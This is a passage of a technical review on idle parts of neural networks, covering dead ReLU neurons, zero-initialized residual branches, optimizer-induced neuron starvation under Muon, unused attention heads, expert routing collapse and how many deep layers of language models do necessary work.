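Rister and Rubin explain that residual connections do not prevent neurons from dying, but they create a path around a dead layer so that it no longer kills the layers after it. They argue that U-Net, a network for marking regions in medical images, has skip paths so short that it could keep working with its innermost layers disabled. They infer this from U-Net's architecture and did not test it.

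Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU*, studied how neurons die during training. For a single ReLU with weights w, a bias b and normally distributed inputs, the share of inputs that activate it is

Φ(b / ‖w‖)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. At a ratio of −4, only about 3 inputs in 100,000 activate the neuron, so it gets almost no gradient. Momentum can make the weights overshoot and end up in this region. In their experiments, more neurons died when the target values varied little, but only if the optimizer used momentum. The problem persisted in deeper models and got worse, including in residual networks.

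Dead ReLU neurons can revive while earlier layers are still changing. According to *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), dead ReLUs are common at individual training steps, but few stay dead throughout training.

There is also some evidence that units are less active in layers without skip connections. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained variants of two popular image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Units in layers without skip connections were still far from dead, but they generally ended up active on fewer than half of the inputs, and activity tended to decline toward the output.

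Networks without skip connections may well have more inactive neurons, but their training loss is a better check on whether every layer is used, since a residual network can lose several layers and still train.

### Branches that start at zero

Some training recipes deliberately start with every branch switched off. A very deep network then begins as a pass-through, which makes early training more stable. Whether the branches can later switch on depends on how many of their factors are zero.

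Take a branch that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, next to a second branch that multiplies it by *c*:

y = x + cx + bax

Let the target be 2x and the average of x² be 1. The loss is then (c + ab − 1)², and the gradients are

- for a: 2(c + ab − 1) × b
- for b: 2(c + ab − 1) × a
- for c: 2(c + ab − 1)

The gradient for *a* has *b* as a factor, and the gradient for *b* has *a* as a factor. Suppose first that *c* is fixed at zero, *a* starts at 1 and *b* starts at 0. The branch initially outputs zero, but the gradient for *b* is −2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step moves *b* to 0.2. From the second step on, the gradient for *a* is also nonzero, and the branch learns normally.

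If *a* and *b* both start at zero, both of their gradients are zero, so the first branch never changes. If *c* can train, it closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each step. The loss then falls from 1 to about 0.0001 in twenty steps, and the loss curve gives no sign that the first branch isn't training.

Starting *a* and *b* at a tiny value such as 0.000001 avoids this trap in principle. With *c* fixed at zero, they grow by 20% per step and reach a useful size after about 75 steps, so the branch can learn the task. But if *c* is training as well, it removes the error long before step 75, and *a* and *b* stop growing at about 0.0000026.

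The same reasoning applies to branches made of matrices. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) shows that a branch can usually start learning if only its final matrix is zero, but setting all its layers to zero could remove the gradient.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IDInit*, document a practical case of two zero factors. Several initialization methods set the last weight matrix of each branch to zero, which works if whatever follows the matrix lets gradient through. But many image classifiers follow it with batch normalization, which rescales the signal and multiplies it by a learned number, and a common recipe also starts that number at zero. Some networks also fill part of the signal with zeros when they shrink the image. In either case, the zero weights may get no gradient. Pan and colleagues show a trained residual network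 in which more than half the entries in one block's last weight matrix had never been trained.

Their remedy was to start these weights at plus or minus 0.000001 instead of zero, and all the entries then trained. In a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, this change alone raised accuracy from 87.01% to 92.90%. The network also trained without the change, and an engineer who saw only the 87% accuracy might have accepted it. A single zero factor did much less harm. In a 56-layer network, starting only the batch-normalization multipliers at zero gave 92.32% accuracy, compared with 93.36% for ordinary random initialization.

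A branch can also switch off after a normal start. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small residual networks to output their own input, using targets with added random noise. The skip connections already copy the input perfectly, so the branches have nothing to contribute. In one version, each of the two branches had a single weight matrix W, and in the other, each had a product of two matrices, A × B. Both versions started with the same nonzero branches.

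After 800,000 steps, the single-matrix branches were still active. Their outputs had a combined size of 0.91 times the input's, though they almost exactly canceled each other. The factored branches' outputs had shrunk to 0.0016 times the input's size. Adding ReLUs gave similar results, 0.87 and 0.0028. Training used no weight decay, so the objective did not reward small weights.

Arditi and colleagues attribute the collapse to gradient noise. Each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and over many steps the weights tend to drift toward settings where these pushes are weaker. When A and B are both zero, their gradient is zero for every example, so the pushes stop. Noise can therefore drive an unneeded branch toward this state, and gradient descent can't revive it from there.

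These were toy networks, trained with a constant learning rate and without momentum or Adam, on a task that needed no branches. If a branch is needed, the error pushes its factors to grow, as in the example with *a* and *b*. Still, the feed-forward block of a transformer also has two sets of weights in a row, so an unneeded transformer layer might fade in the same way, though Arditi and colleagues did not test this.

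### Do skip connections keep units alive?

Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that skip connections stop units from being lost. Learning is slow near singularities, which here means settings of the weights at which some weights can change without affecting the loss. For instance, if a ReLU unit in a plain chain has incoming weights and a bias of zero, it always outputs zero, so changing its outgoing weights has no effect. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

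A skip connection gives each unit an extra input from the corresponding unit in the layer below. The unit then stays active even if its trainable incoming weights are all zero, and two units with the same weights still behave differently.

Orhan and Pitkow compared networks with 20 hidden layers of 128 units on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. They estimated how many directions in weight space were nearly flat, meaning that moving along them hardly changed the loss. Early in training, plain networks had the most flat directions and learned slowest, while networks with extra skip connections had the fewest and learned fastest. The differences later shrank and may have reversed slightly.

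Correlations like these could have another cause, such as vanishing gradients. To address this, Orhan and Pitkow pulled the biases of a plain network toward different random values, which makes identical units impossible and dead ones less likely. Training accuracy improved, even though early gradients vanished just as badly as before. Residual networks still did better, and Orhan and Pitkow stress that removing singularities is only part of why skip connections help.

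Their result is compatible with dead branches because of what they count as a unit. In their residual network,

x_(ℓ+1) = ReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ + b_(ℓ+1)) + x_ℓ

and a unit is one entry of x_(ℓ+1), after the addition. If W_ℓ and b_(ℓ+1) are zero, every unit in the layer simply copies the one below. The units are active and carry information, but the layer's trainable part contributes nothing. By the standard of functional use, that part is idle.

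Their argument also does not cover the idle half of Alain and Bengio's network. That network had one skip connection around 64 layers, so the units inside the bypassed segment had no skip inputs to keep them active. A skip around every layer is safer. Orhan and Pitkow found that with such skips, the gradient did not shrink toward the early layers at the start of training, so each branch could learn from the first step. This makes a long dead segment less likely in a modern transformer than in Alain and Bengio's 2016 experiment, but the loss would be no more likely to reveal one.

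Skip connections don't remove every flat direction either. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) develops a theory of directions in weight space along which moving the weights no longer changes a model's predictions, and works out how these directions behave in residual streams, attention and plain layers.

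## How many neurons, attention heads and experts sit idle in trained language models?

A language model can train well even if some of its parts are idle, so researchers have had to look for idle parts inside trained models. Their counts range from about 1% of a model's neurons to more than 70% of the neurons in a single layer. The studies examined different models and defined "idle" differently, and some of the components included in the highest counts may become active on other inputs.

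### Silent neurons in OPT

The 70% figure comes from OPT, an older family of language models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion weights. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's output is either zero or positive, which makes silent neurons easy to recognize. In 2023, Voita and colleagues ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code, legal documents and parliamentary debates, and recorded which neurons fired. In some layers of the 66-billion-weight model, more than 70% of the 36,864 neurons never fired, which is at least 25,000 neurons in each of those layers.

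The silent neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more of them, and their other neurons fired less often. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers detect shallow patterns, such as particular words, and that these are few enough for a large model to give many of them their own neuron. Later layers handle too many ideas for that, so the ideas have to share neurons. As evidence, they found 5,351 neurons in the largest model that each responded to only a handful of tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling".

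This explains why early neurons fire rarely, but it doesn't show whether the silent ones can fire at all. Voita and colleagues thought the silent neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. That would fit the explanation well, since a neuron that responds to only one pattern will stay silent if that pattern never appears.

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, removed whole feed-forward blocks from the same model and measured its accuracy on 14 tasks, such as answering science questions. When the prompt contained no solved examples or only one, removing the block from any one of the first 30 layers left accuracy on most tasks about the same or improved it. When the prompt contained five solved examples, some of the early blocks mattered. So whether a block looked idle depended on the prompt, even in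 the half of the network with all the silent neurons.

Most recent language models have replaced ReLU with smoother functions such as SiLU, whose output is almost never exactly zero. Counting zeros no longer identifies idle neurons in these models, so researchers have to decide how close to zero an output must be for a neuron to count as idle.

### Neurons that the optimizer starves

Several recent large models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5, were trained with an optimizer called Muon. *Aurora*, from Tilde Research, shows how Muon can leave some neurons with almost no updates.

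Take the incoming weights of a layer's m neurons and stack them in a matrix W, with one row per neuron and one column for each of the n numbers in the residual stream. Feed-forward blocks usually have more neurons than the stream has numbers, so W is tall: m is greater than n. Muon keeps a running average M of the recent gradients for W and factors it as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and V is a rotation (or reflection). Σ holds n numbers, the singular values, which measure how strong the gradient is in each of n independent directions. Muon drops Σ and changes W by −η U Vᵀ, where η is the learning rate. All n directions then get steps of the same size, even those where the gradient was weak.

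Treating all directions equally does not treat all neurons equally. Leaving η aside, the squared size of neuron i's update is

ℓ_i = ‖row i of U‖²

which is the neuron's leverage score. (V drops out because a rotation doesn't change the length of a row.) The scores add up to n, so their average is n/m. In a square matrix, every row of U has length one and all neurons get equally large updates. In a tall matrix, there are more neurons than directions, and some neurons can end up with almost nothing. The Tilde researchers prove that if row i of M has length at most ε, then

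ℓ_i ≤ ε² / σ_n²

where σ_n is the smallest singular value of M. Unless σ_n is itself very small, a neuron with weak gradients gets a weak update.

For example, suppose the stream has two numbers and the layer has three neurons, whose rows in M are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0). Muon's update is almost identical to M, so the third neuron moves only about a hundredth as far as the others. Its leverage score is about 0.0001, compared with an average of 2/3. Removing the first neuron makes the matrix square, and Muon then moves both remaining neurons by the full amount. Adam would not shrink the third neuron's updates in either case, because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's own gradients.

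Starvation can then sustain itself, because the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights depends on its outgoing weights, and vice versa. If one set hardly learns, the other gets little gradient too. The Tilde researchers suspect that this happens under Muon, since the outgoing weights in their models also had very uneven leverage scores. The incoming weights fell into two groups, with scores near n/m in one and near zero in the other. This division appeared early in training and mostly persisted. In a model with 1.1 billion weights, the neurons with the lowest scores collapsed early and never recovered.

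They then looked for dead neurons in two models that other organizations had released. The first was Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion weights from Essential AI. They froze its weights, fed it text and accumulated gradients for a thousand steps, as if training were about to continue. They counted a neuron as dead if it met two conditions:

- its leverage score was below 1% of the average in both of its sets of incoming weights (Rnj-1's neurons have two, whose results the model multiplies together)
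- its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median

On each of four datasets, between 5,626 and 5,633 of the model's 524,288 neurons, or about 1.1%, were dead by this standard. Nearly the same neurons were dead each time. Most were in the early layers, and beyond layer ten the share of dead neurons was consistently below 0.1%.

The second model, Laguna-XS.2, has 33.4 billion weights. Its first layer has an ordinary feed-forward block, and the later layers use experts. About 28.6% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead, and again nearly the same neurons were dead on each dataset. The experts didn't have this problem. Each expert has fewer neurons than the stream has numbers, so its matrices are wide instead of tall, and Muon gives every row of a wide matrix the same leverage. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because it predicts which layers of the same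 model should have dead neurons.

The loss would not have revealed this in either model. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, losing 1.1% of the weights of a model the size of Rnj-1 raises the predicted loss by about 0.0006 nats. That is about a quarter of the variation between random seeds that Ajroldi and colleagues measured in a much smaller model. In Laguna-XS.2, the dead neurons hold less than 0.2% of all weights.

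The Tilde researchers call their study of released models preliminary. They had only the finished weights, so they could not follow the neurons through training. A neuron that has settled on a stable, useful feature may also get little gradient. The activation condition helps to avoid counting such neurons as dead, and it made a difference because some neurons in later layers had low leverage but large activations. The researchers chose both thresholds because those values worked well in their own models. They also suspect that the share of dead neurons depends strongly on model size and on the scale of the starting weights, so the 1.1% and 28.6% may not hold for other models that use Muon.

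### Does reviving the neurons help?

The simplest remedy is to rescale the rows of each tall update to the same length. U-NorMuon, a version of Muon that does this, eliminated dead neurons in all the Tilde researchers' runs. In a model with 340 million weights, it lowered the validation loss from 2.591 to 2.561. Rescaling the rows of every matrix, including those where starvation can't occur, lowered the loss slightly less, to 2.568.

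However, rescaling disturbs the equal treatment of directions that makes Muon work. The Aurora optimizer alternates between equalizing the rows and equalizing the directions until the update nearly satisfies both conditions. It reached a lower validation loss than Muon at both 340 million and 1.1 billion weights, and its advantage grew as the feed-forward blocks got wider, as expected if starvation is worse in taller matrices.

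At 1.1 billion weights, Aurora averaged 57.2% on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 56.0% for Muon. Nearly all of that gain came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, on which Aurora scored 38.8% and Muon 29.7%. On the other seven tests, Aurora averaged 59.8% and Muon 59.7%. U-NorMuon, which also prevents neuron death, averaged only 55.5% overall and scored 29.1% on MMLU. So preventing neuron death probably doesn't explain Aurora's MMLU gain on its own, even if dead neurons contributed to Muon's higher loss.

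A different experiment gives a cleaner comparison of the loss with and without dead neurons. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, wanted most neurons to be silent on any given token, because a computer can then skip their calculations. They returned to ReLU and added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = c × (average absolute activation over all tokens, neurons and layers)

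The penalty pushes every active neuron toward zero. A neuron dies if the penalty pushes it so far that its ReLU is off for every token.

With c at the recommended value of 0.00002, a model with 1.5 billion weights used an average of 29 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer on a given token, compared with 911 without the penalty. More than 30% of neurons were dead, meaning they did not fire at all during a training step of about a million tokens. Most of this happened within the first thousand steps. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty, a difference that Cetin and colleagues consider too small to matter. The prediction loss rose from 2.255 without the penalty to 2.297 with it.

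A further run suggests that dead neurons were not the main cause of that rise. After every training step, Cetin and colleagues took the neurons that had stayed inactive, shrank by a tenth the weights that kept them off, and added a little random noise. This almost completely eliminated dead neurons, while the average number of active neurons per token stayed at 29. The loss was 2.298 instead of 2.297, and accuracy rose slightly to 46.6%. Two models can therefore have practically the same loss when one has over 30% dead neurons and the other has almost none. The penalty seems to have raised the loss mainly by limiting how many neurons could be active for each token.

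A million tokens is a short test, however, so the 30% may include some neurons that were only dormant.

### Neurons that weight decay wears down

Weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks weights during training, can also put neurons out of use. Whether it does depends on a detail of the optimizer. In the older method, known as L2 regularization, the program adds λw to the gradient g of each weight w, where λ is a small constant, and Adam then rescales the sum:

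step = η × (g + λw) / (typical size of g + λw)

The decay term hardly matters for a weight with a strong gradient. But if g is tiny compared with λw, the decay term is almost the whole sum, and the rescaling enlarges it to a full-sized step toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.002, a weight of 0.1 would then reach zero in about fifty steps, however small λ is. AdamW avoids this by applying the decay separately, after rescaling the gradient. At the same learning rate and a decay setting of 0.1, decay alone would take about 3,500 steps to halve the weight.

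In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) looked for nearly unused neurons in a language model with 30 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. They counted a neuron as nearly unused if its outgoing weights were less than a tenth as large as the average in its block.

| Training method | Neurons nearly unused | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with L2 | 23.9% | 1.378 |
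| Adam with L2, decay adjusted for each neuron | 1.3% | 1.367 |
| AdamW | 0.9% | 1.330 |

In the adjusted version, a neuron with a tenth of the average gradient also gets a tenth of the average decay. This brought more than a fifth of the model's 9,216 neurons back into use but lowered the loss by only 0.011. AdamW lowered the loss by another 0.037 with almost no change in the number of unused neurons, so the three losses are a poor guide to how many neurons each model uses. As in OPT and Rnj-1, the early layers were the worst affected, with about half of the neurons in the first two blocks ending up nearly unused.

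These figures are based on the size of the outgoing weights, but a neuron with small outgoing weights can still have an effect if its activation is large. Sager and colleagues checked their measure against ablation in small networks that learn arithmetic, and the two broadly agreed. They don't recommend using Adam with L2. AdamW is more common for language models, so the 24% is best taken as a demonstration of the mechanism. They found that Muon also left many neurons nearly unused in the arithmetic networks, but those runs used L2 decay, so they don't test the leverage explanation in *Aurora*.

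The arithmetic networks also show that neurons can fall out of use late in training. One network had 256 neurons in its first hidden layer and learned to add numbers modulo 31. When it first got every training example right, it was using the equivalent of about 255 neurons, judging by their outgoing weights, but it still failed on new examples. By the time it got 95% of new examples right, it was using the equivalent of between 151 and 172.

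The nearly unused neurons were dormant rather than dead, since the network could later use them to learn a related task. When Sager and colleagues retrained the network to subtract, it needed about 650 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach 90% accuracy on new examples. When they deleted those neurons before retraining, it needed about 1,200, even though the deletion had not harmed its addition.

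### Attention heads that add almost nothing

An attention head that has nothing useful to contribute can go idle by putting most of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero. It can't set all its attention weights to zero, because the weights it uses to average value vectors always add up to one. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It is usually the first token, which every later position can attend to. If a head puts 95% of its attention on a first token with a value vector of length 0.02, and the rest on tokens with value vectors of length 1, its output has a length of at most 0.069.

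A head can have a small output without a sink if it spreads its attention over several tokens that all have tiny value vectors. It can also have a sink but an output that is not small, if the first token's value vector is not small. The twelve measures that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared therefore cover value vectors and outputs as well as attention. Half of them compare a head with the other heads in its layer. The researchers applied all twelve to 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

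The test of whether the flagged heads were really inactive was to set their outputs to zero and give the model the MMLU questions. On average, more than 12% of heads could be set to zero with accuracy staying within 1% of the original. The average size of a head's output relative to the rest of its layer was the best measure of inactivity in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. Looking only for attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads.

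The 12% is an average over inputs, and the set of zeroed heads changed from one input to the next, so the result doesn't mean that anyone could permanently delete 12% of the heads. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can also miss some of the effect of zeroing heads, since the loss can rise without changing which answer the model ranks first.

Sinks also explain the head in Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text but matters on computer code. On Wikipedia, it attends almost entirely to a sink, while on code it spreads its attention over other tokens. Guo and colleagues found this head after results from a small artificial task led them to predict that real language models would contain heads that switch between the two states.

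The figures for attention heads are much higher. Bansal and colleagues removed about 70% of the 4,608 heads in OPT-66B with little loss of average accuracy on their 14 tasks, but they removed a different set for each task, choosing the heads least important to it. When they used a single ranking for all tasks, average accuracy with five solved examples in the prompt fell from 59% to 57% with 60% of the heads removed, and to 53% with 70% removed. Many of these heads probably did work that other heads could take over, or were useful for something outside the 14 tasks and may still have lowered the loss on ordinary text.

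### Experts that get few tokens

In a model with experts, most of the network is idle by design on any one token. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. This lets developers add weights without adding much computation per token. But some experts may get hardly any tokens. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes this as routing collapse, in which the router keeps sending tokens to the same few experts and the rest stay undertrained.

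Feedback between the router and the experts can cause a collapse. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives. If it starts with slightly more tokens than the others, it improves faster, and the router then has reason to send it even more. For two experts, let x be the difference between their router scores, so that the first gets the share p = 1/(1 + e^−x) of tokens. A simple model of the feedback is

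dx/dt = β(2p − 1) − x

where β is the strength of the feedback and the last term pulls the scores back together. If β is below 2, a small imbalance fades away. If β is 3, the smallest imbalance grows until one expert gets 93% of the tokens and the other 7%.

*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) analyzes a model of this general kind in more detail. In that model, positive feedback alone can produce an abrupt shift to an uneven load. The model also shows hysteresis, meaning the shift doesn't reverse as soon as its causes go away. Real training involves many more experts, noise and deliberate balancing, so the model shows only one way a collapse could happen.

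Developers usually counteract the feedback with a second term in the loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the common form for n experts:

balancing loss = n × (f_1 P_1 + f_2 P_2 + … + f_n P_n)

Here f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. Suppose each token goes to one of eight experts. If the load is even, every f_i and P_i is 1/8 and the balancing loss is 1. If one expert gets every token and all the probability, the loss is 8. Training adds this term, multiplied by a small constant, to the prediction loss. An engineer who logs the two terms separately gets a warning of collapse that the prediction loss alone doesn't provide.

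A balancing term that is too strong can hurt the model, because it may make the router send a token to a less suitable expert. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) notes that this conflict between balancing the load and choosing the best expert can slow training or limit the final quality. A newer method leaves the loss unchanged and gives each expert a bias, a number added to its router score when the router chooses experts. After each step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underloaded ones.

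Weak balancing can leave experts underused in many layers. *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026), a survey, cites work in which about a third of the expert layers drifted toward sending everything to a single expert. At least part of that work concerns models that generate content for a given category, so the figure may not apply to language models. The survey also suggests finding underused experts by comparing each expert's load with an even share. If the router picks 2 of 64 experts for each token, an even share is 3.125% of tokens, and any expert that receives less is worth checking.

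An expert can fall well below the reference point and still learn, though. With only a tenth of its even share, it would still process about 3,000 tokens in a batch of a million and get gradient from all of them. It would learn more slowly than the others, but it might learn something they don't.

Even good models use some experts more than others. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) measured the routing in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on batches of mathematics problems and found an uneven load in every layer. The paper treats mild imbalance as a natural result of specialization and warns that forcing an even load could disrupt what the experts have learned. That seems plausible, since an expert in French or legal language would probably get few tokens from mathematics problems. But the routing counts would look much the same if that expert had never learned anything,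 so the next step would be to run the model on French and legal text as well.

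## Do the deeper layers of language models do necessary work?

An idle layer wastes far more weights than an idle neuron. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, each with close to a billion weights. Researchers have removed nearly half of those layers while the model kept most of its accuracy on exam questions. Other researchers have found that similar-looking layers still lower the loss, and that removing one apparently idle layer can ruin a model. Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "necessary."

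### Cutting out half the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that a run of layers should be safe to remove if the residual stream is nearly the same after the run as before it. For a run of n layers starting at layer ℓ, they measured the change as an angle:

d = (1/π) × arccos( x_ℓ · x_(ℓ+n) / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_(ℓ+n)‖) )

Here x_ℓ is the stream entering layer ℓ at the last token of a text. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. Gromov and colleagues averaged the distance over many texts, deleted the run of layers with the smallest average distance and connected the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model by fine-tuning it briefly on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

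The experiment covered seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. As more layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat and then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. The fall came after removing 45–55% of layers for the Llama-2 models, about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. The most similar layers were generally the deep ones, except for the very last. Deleting the deepest layers but keeping the last one worked almost as well as choosing layers by similarity after healing, but very badly without it.

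After healing (brief fine-tuning), the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, even where MMLU accuracy barely moved. Llama-2-70B also got worse at GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) with any amount of pruning. So the deleted layers had been lowering the loss, and healing did not fully make up for their removal.

### What the second half does

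Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran an intact Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems and compared the length of each layer's output with the length of the residual stream. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Most layers before the drop partly canceled what was already in the stream, while those after it mostly strengthened it.

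Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. Skipping an early layer changed the later outputs a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for predicting the next token. Skipping most of the layers in the second half, one at a time and only up to a certain position in the text, had almost no effect on predictions after that position. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the current prediction mostly independently of each other, without producing results that later layers or positions use.

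Another test used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the stream at an earlier layer. From about the middle of the network onward, the resulting predictions moved quickly toward the model's final prediction.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a deeper model does anything new with its extra layers. They trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the large one. This suggests the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers.

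Refining a model's token probabilities can lower the training loss without changing the model's first choice. For example, raising the correct token's probability from 90% to 95% lowers the loss at that position by 0.054 nats. Some researchers still consider it wasteful to devote half of a model to this refinement, because most applications need only the few most likely tokens.

### How many layers count as effective?

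Effective depth is the number of layers that make a substantial difference to the output under a stated measure. The choice of measure matters a great deal. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried three on models from the Qwen 2.5 family:

- the depth at which layers switch from canceling the stream to strengthening it
- the depth at which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the logit-lens reading and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
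- the depth at which the five likeliest tokens in the two predictions begin to overlap by more than 30%

For Qwen2.5-32B on HellaSwag, these three measures gave an effective depth of 69%, 95% and 97% of the 64 layers. On the canceling measure, between 56% and 69% of the layers were effective in all twelve models tested, so larger models had more effective layers but also more ineffective ones. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use a larger share of their layers.

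Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the effective depth under the divergence measure was layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on competition mathematics. All three measures also base effective depth on a turning point in the network, but layers beyond that point can still lower the loss.

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same width but different depths, then replaced one layer at a time with the linear map that best imitated it. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%.

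| Layers | Weights (billions) | Effective layers | Validation loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 | 12 | 2.619 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 13 | 2.614 |
| 24 | 1.7 | 15 | 2.605 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 18 | 2.600 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the effective share as 0.75 for the 12-layer model and 0.53 for the 32-layer one, which would be nine and seventeen layers.)

The 14 other layers in the deepest model may still do useful work. The test's threshold, a 10% rise from a loss of 2.600, is 0.26 nats. That is more than twice the rise the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts if 90% of a 70-billion-weight model were dead, so a layer could fall well short of the threshold and still matter. The test also keeps whatever a layer does linearly, so it would count a layer that did useful but purely linear work as ineffective. Still, the 32-layer model's loss is only 0.018 nats lower than the 12-layer model's, even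 though it has about 2.5 times as many weights.

### The curse of depth

One proposed explanation is that the standard transformer design makes it hard for late layers to change the stream much. Most language models normalize each block's input by rescaling a copy of the stream to a standard size. At the start of training, every block therefore produces an output of about the same size, however large the stream has become. The stream is the sum of these outputs, so it grows with each block, and each later output is a smaller fraction of it.

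*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives how the length of the residual stream grows with depth. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared length of the stream after ℓ layers is ℓ on average, so its length is about √ℓ. Under this assumption, the fifth layer turns the stream, which has a length of about 2 at that point, by about 27 degrees, while the 80th layer turns it by only about 6 degrees.

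The layer's response to changes in the stream shrinks too. Normalization divides the stream by its length, so a small change in the stream is much smaller when it reaches a late layer's weights. In the gradient factor I + J_ℓ from earlier, J_ℓ therefore gets closer to zero, and the layer gets closer to the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. Muhtar and colleagues measured this and found that layers in their deeper models were closer to the identity. They credit the name "curse of depth" to a 2025 paper, *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, which derived the effect by assuming that the stream's variance grows exponentially.

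A late layer could compensate for the growth of the residual stream by producing larger outputs. But as Csordás and colleagues point out, most developers train with weight decay, which discourages the large weights this would require. Larger outputs would also make the stream grow faster, so the next layers would need even larger outputs to compensate.

The same arithmetic shows why a layer that barely changes the stream can still be useful. In the random-vector example, each of layers 41 to 80 turns the stream by 9 degrees or less, but together they turn it by 45 degrees. The example also predicts that a layer's influence declines gradually with depth. Csordás and colleagues instead found a sharp drop in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, so growth of the stream is probably not the whole explanation.

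### Do the remedies lower the loss?

The best-known remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, shrinks the normalized input of layer ℓ. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a training recipe for small language models, gives the formula:

input to layer ℓ = (1/√ℓ) × normalized stream

LayerNorm Scaling aims to slow the stream's growth and give deeper layers a proportional influence. But the random-vector example suggests that it could reduce their relative influence instead. If each layer's output shrinks along with its input, the stream has a length of about 2.2 after 79 layers instead of 8.9, but layer 80 adds a vector of length 0.11 instead of 1. That vector is about 5% of the stream's length, compared with 11% without scaling. Training could change these proportions, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) similarly found that LayerNorm Scaling concentrated computation in the earlier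 layers of trained models and did not make later layers more useful. It also found that models that started shallow and gained layers during training generally made more use of their depth.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several designs at depths of up to 512 layers. With LayerNorm Scaling, the validation loss got worse beyond 96 layers. With ordinary normalization before each block, it improved up to 256 layers but was worse at 512. With DeepNet, an older method for very deep transformers, it improved with each increase in depth. The paper's own method, which widens the residual stream instead of damping it, had the lowest loss at every depth, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

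*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces the usual normalization with a function that limits extreme values, and proves that under suitable settings the variance grows less than with LayerNorm Scaling. But lower variance is not enough by itself. When Muhtar and colleagues increased weight decay in a model with 1.2 billion weights, the variance kept falling, but the loss fell only up to a point, and at the strongest setting the model collapsed, with a perplexity of 773.

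Muhtar and colleagues tested weight decay because they suspected that sparsity of several kinds would limit the variance. They also tried sharing parts of the attention calculation between heads, and using experts:

| Change | Validation loss (nats) | Share of effective layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0 to 0.1 | 2.749 to 2.697 | 75% to 81% |
| Weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 | 2.697 to 2.744 | 81% to 69% |
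| Groups of 16 heads share keys and values | 2.676 to 2.672 | 81% to 87% |
| Experts instead of ordinary feed-forward blocks | 2.676 to 2.626 | 81% to 94% |

In each row the loss is lower when more layers are effective, but this doesn't show that using more layers caused the improvement. The model with experts has 7 billion weights in total, compared with 1 billion in the ordinary model, and would probably have done better anyway.

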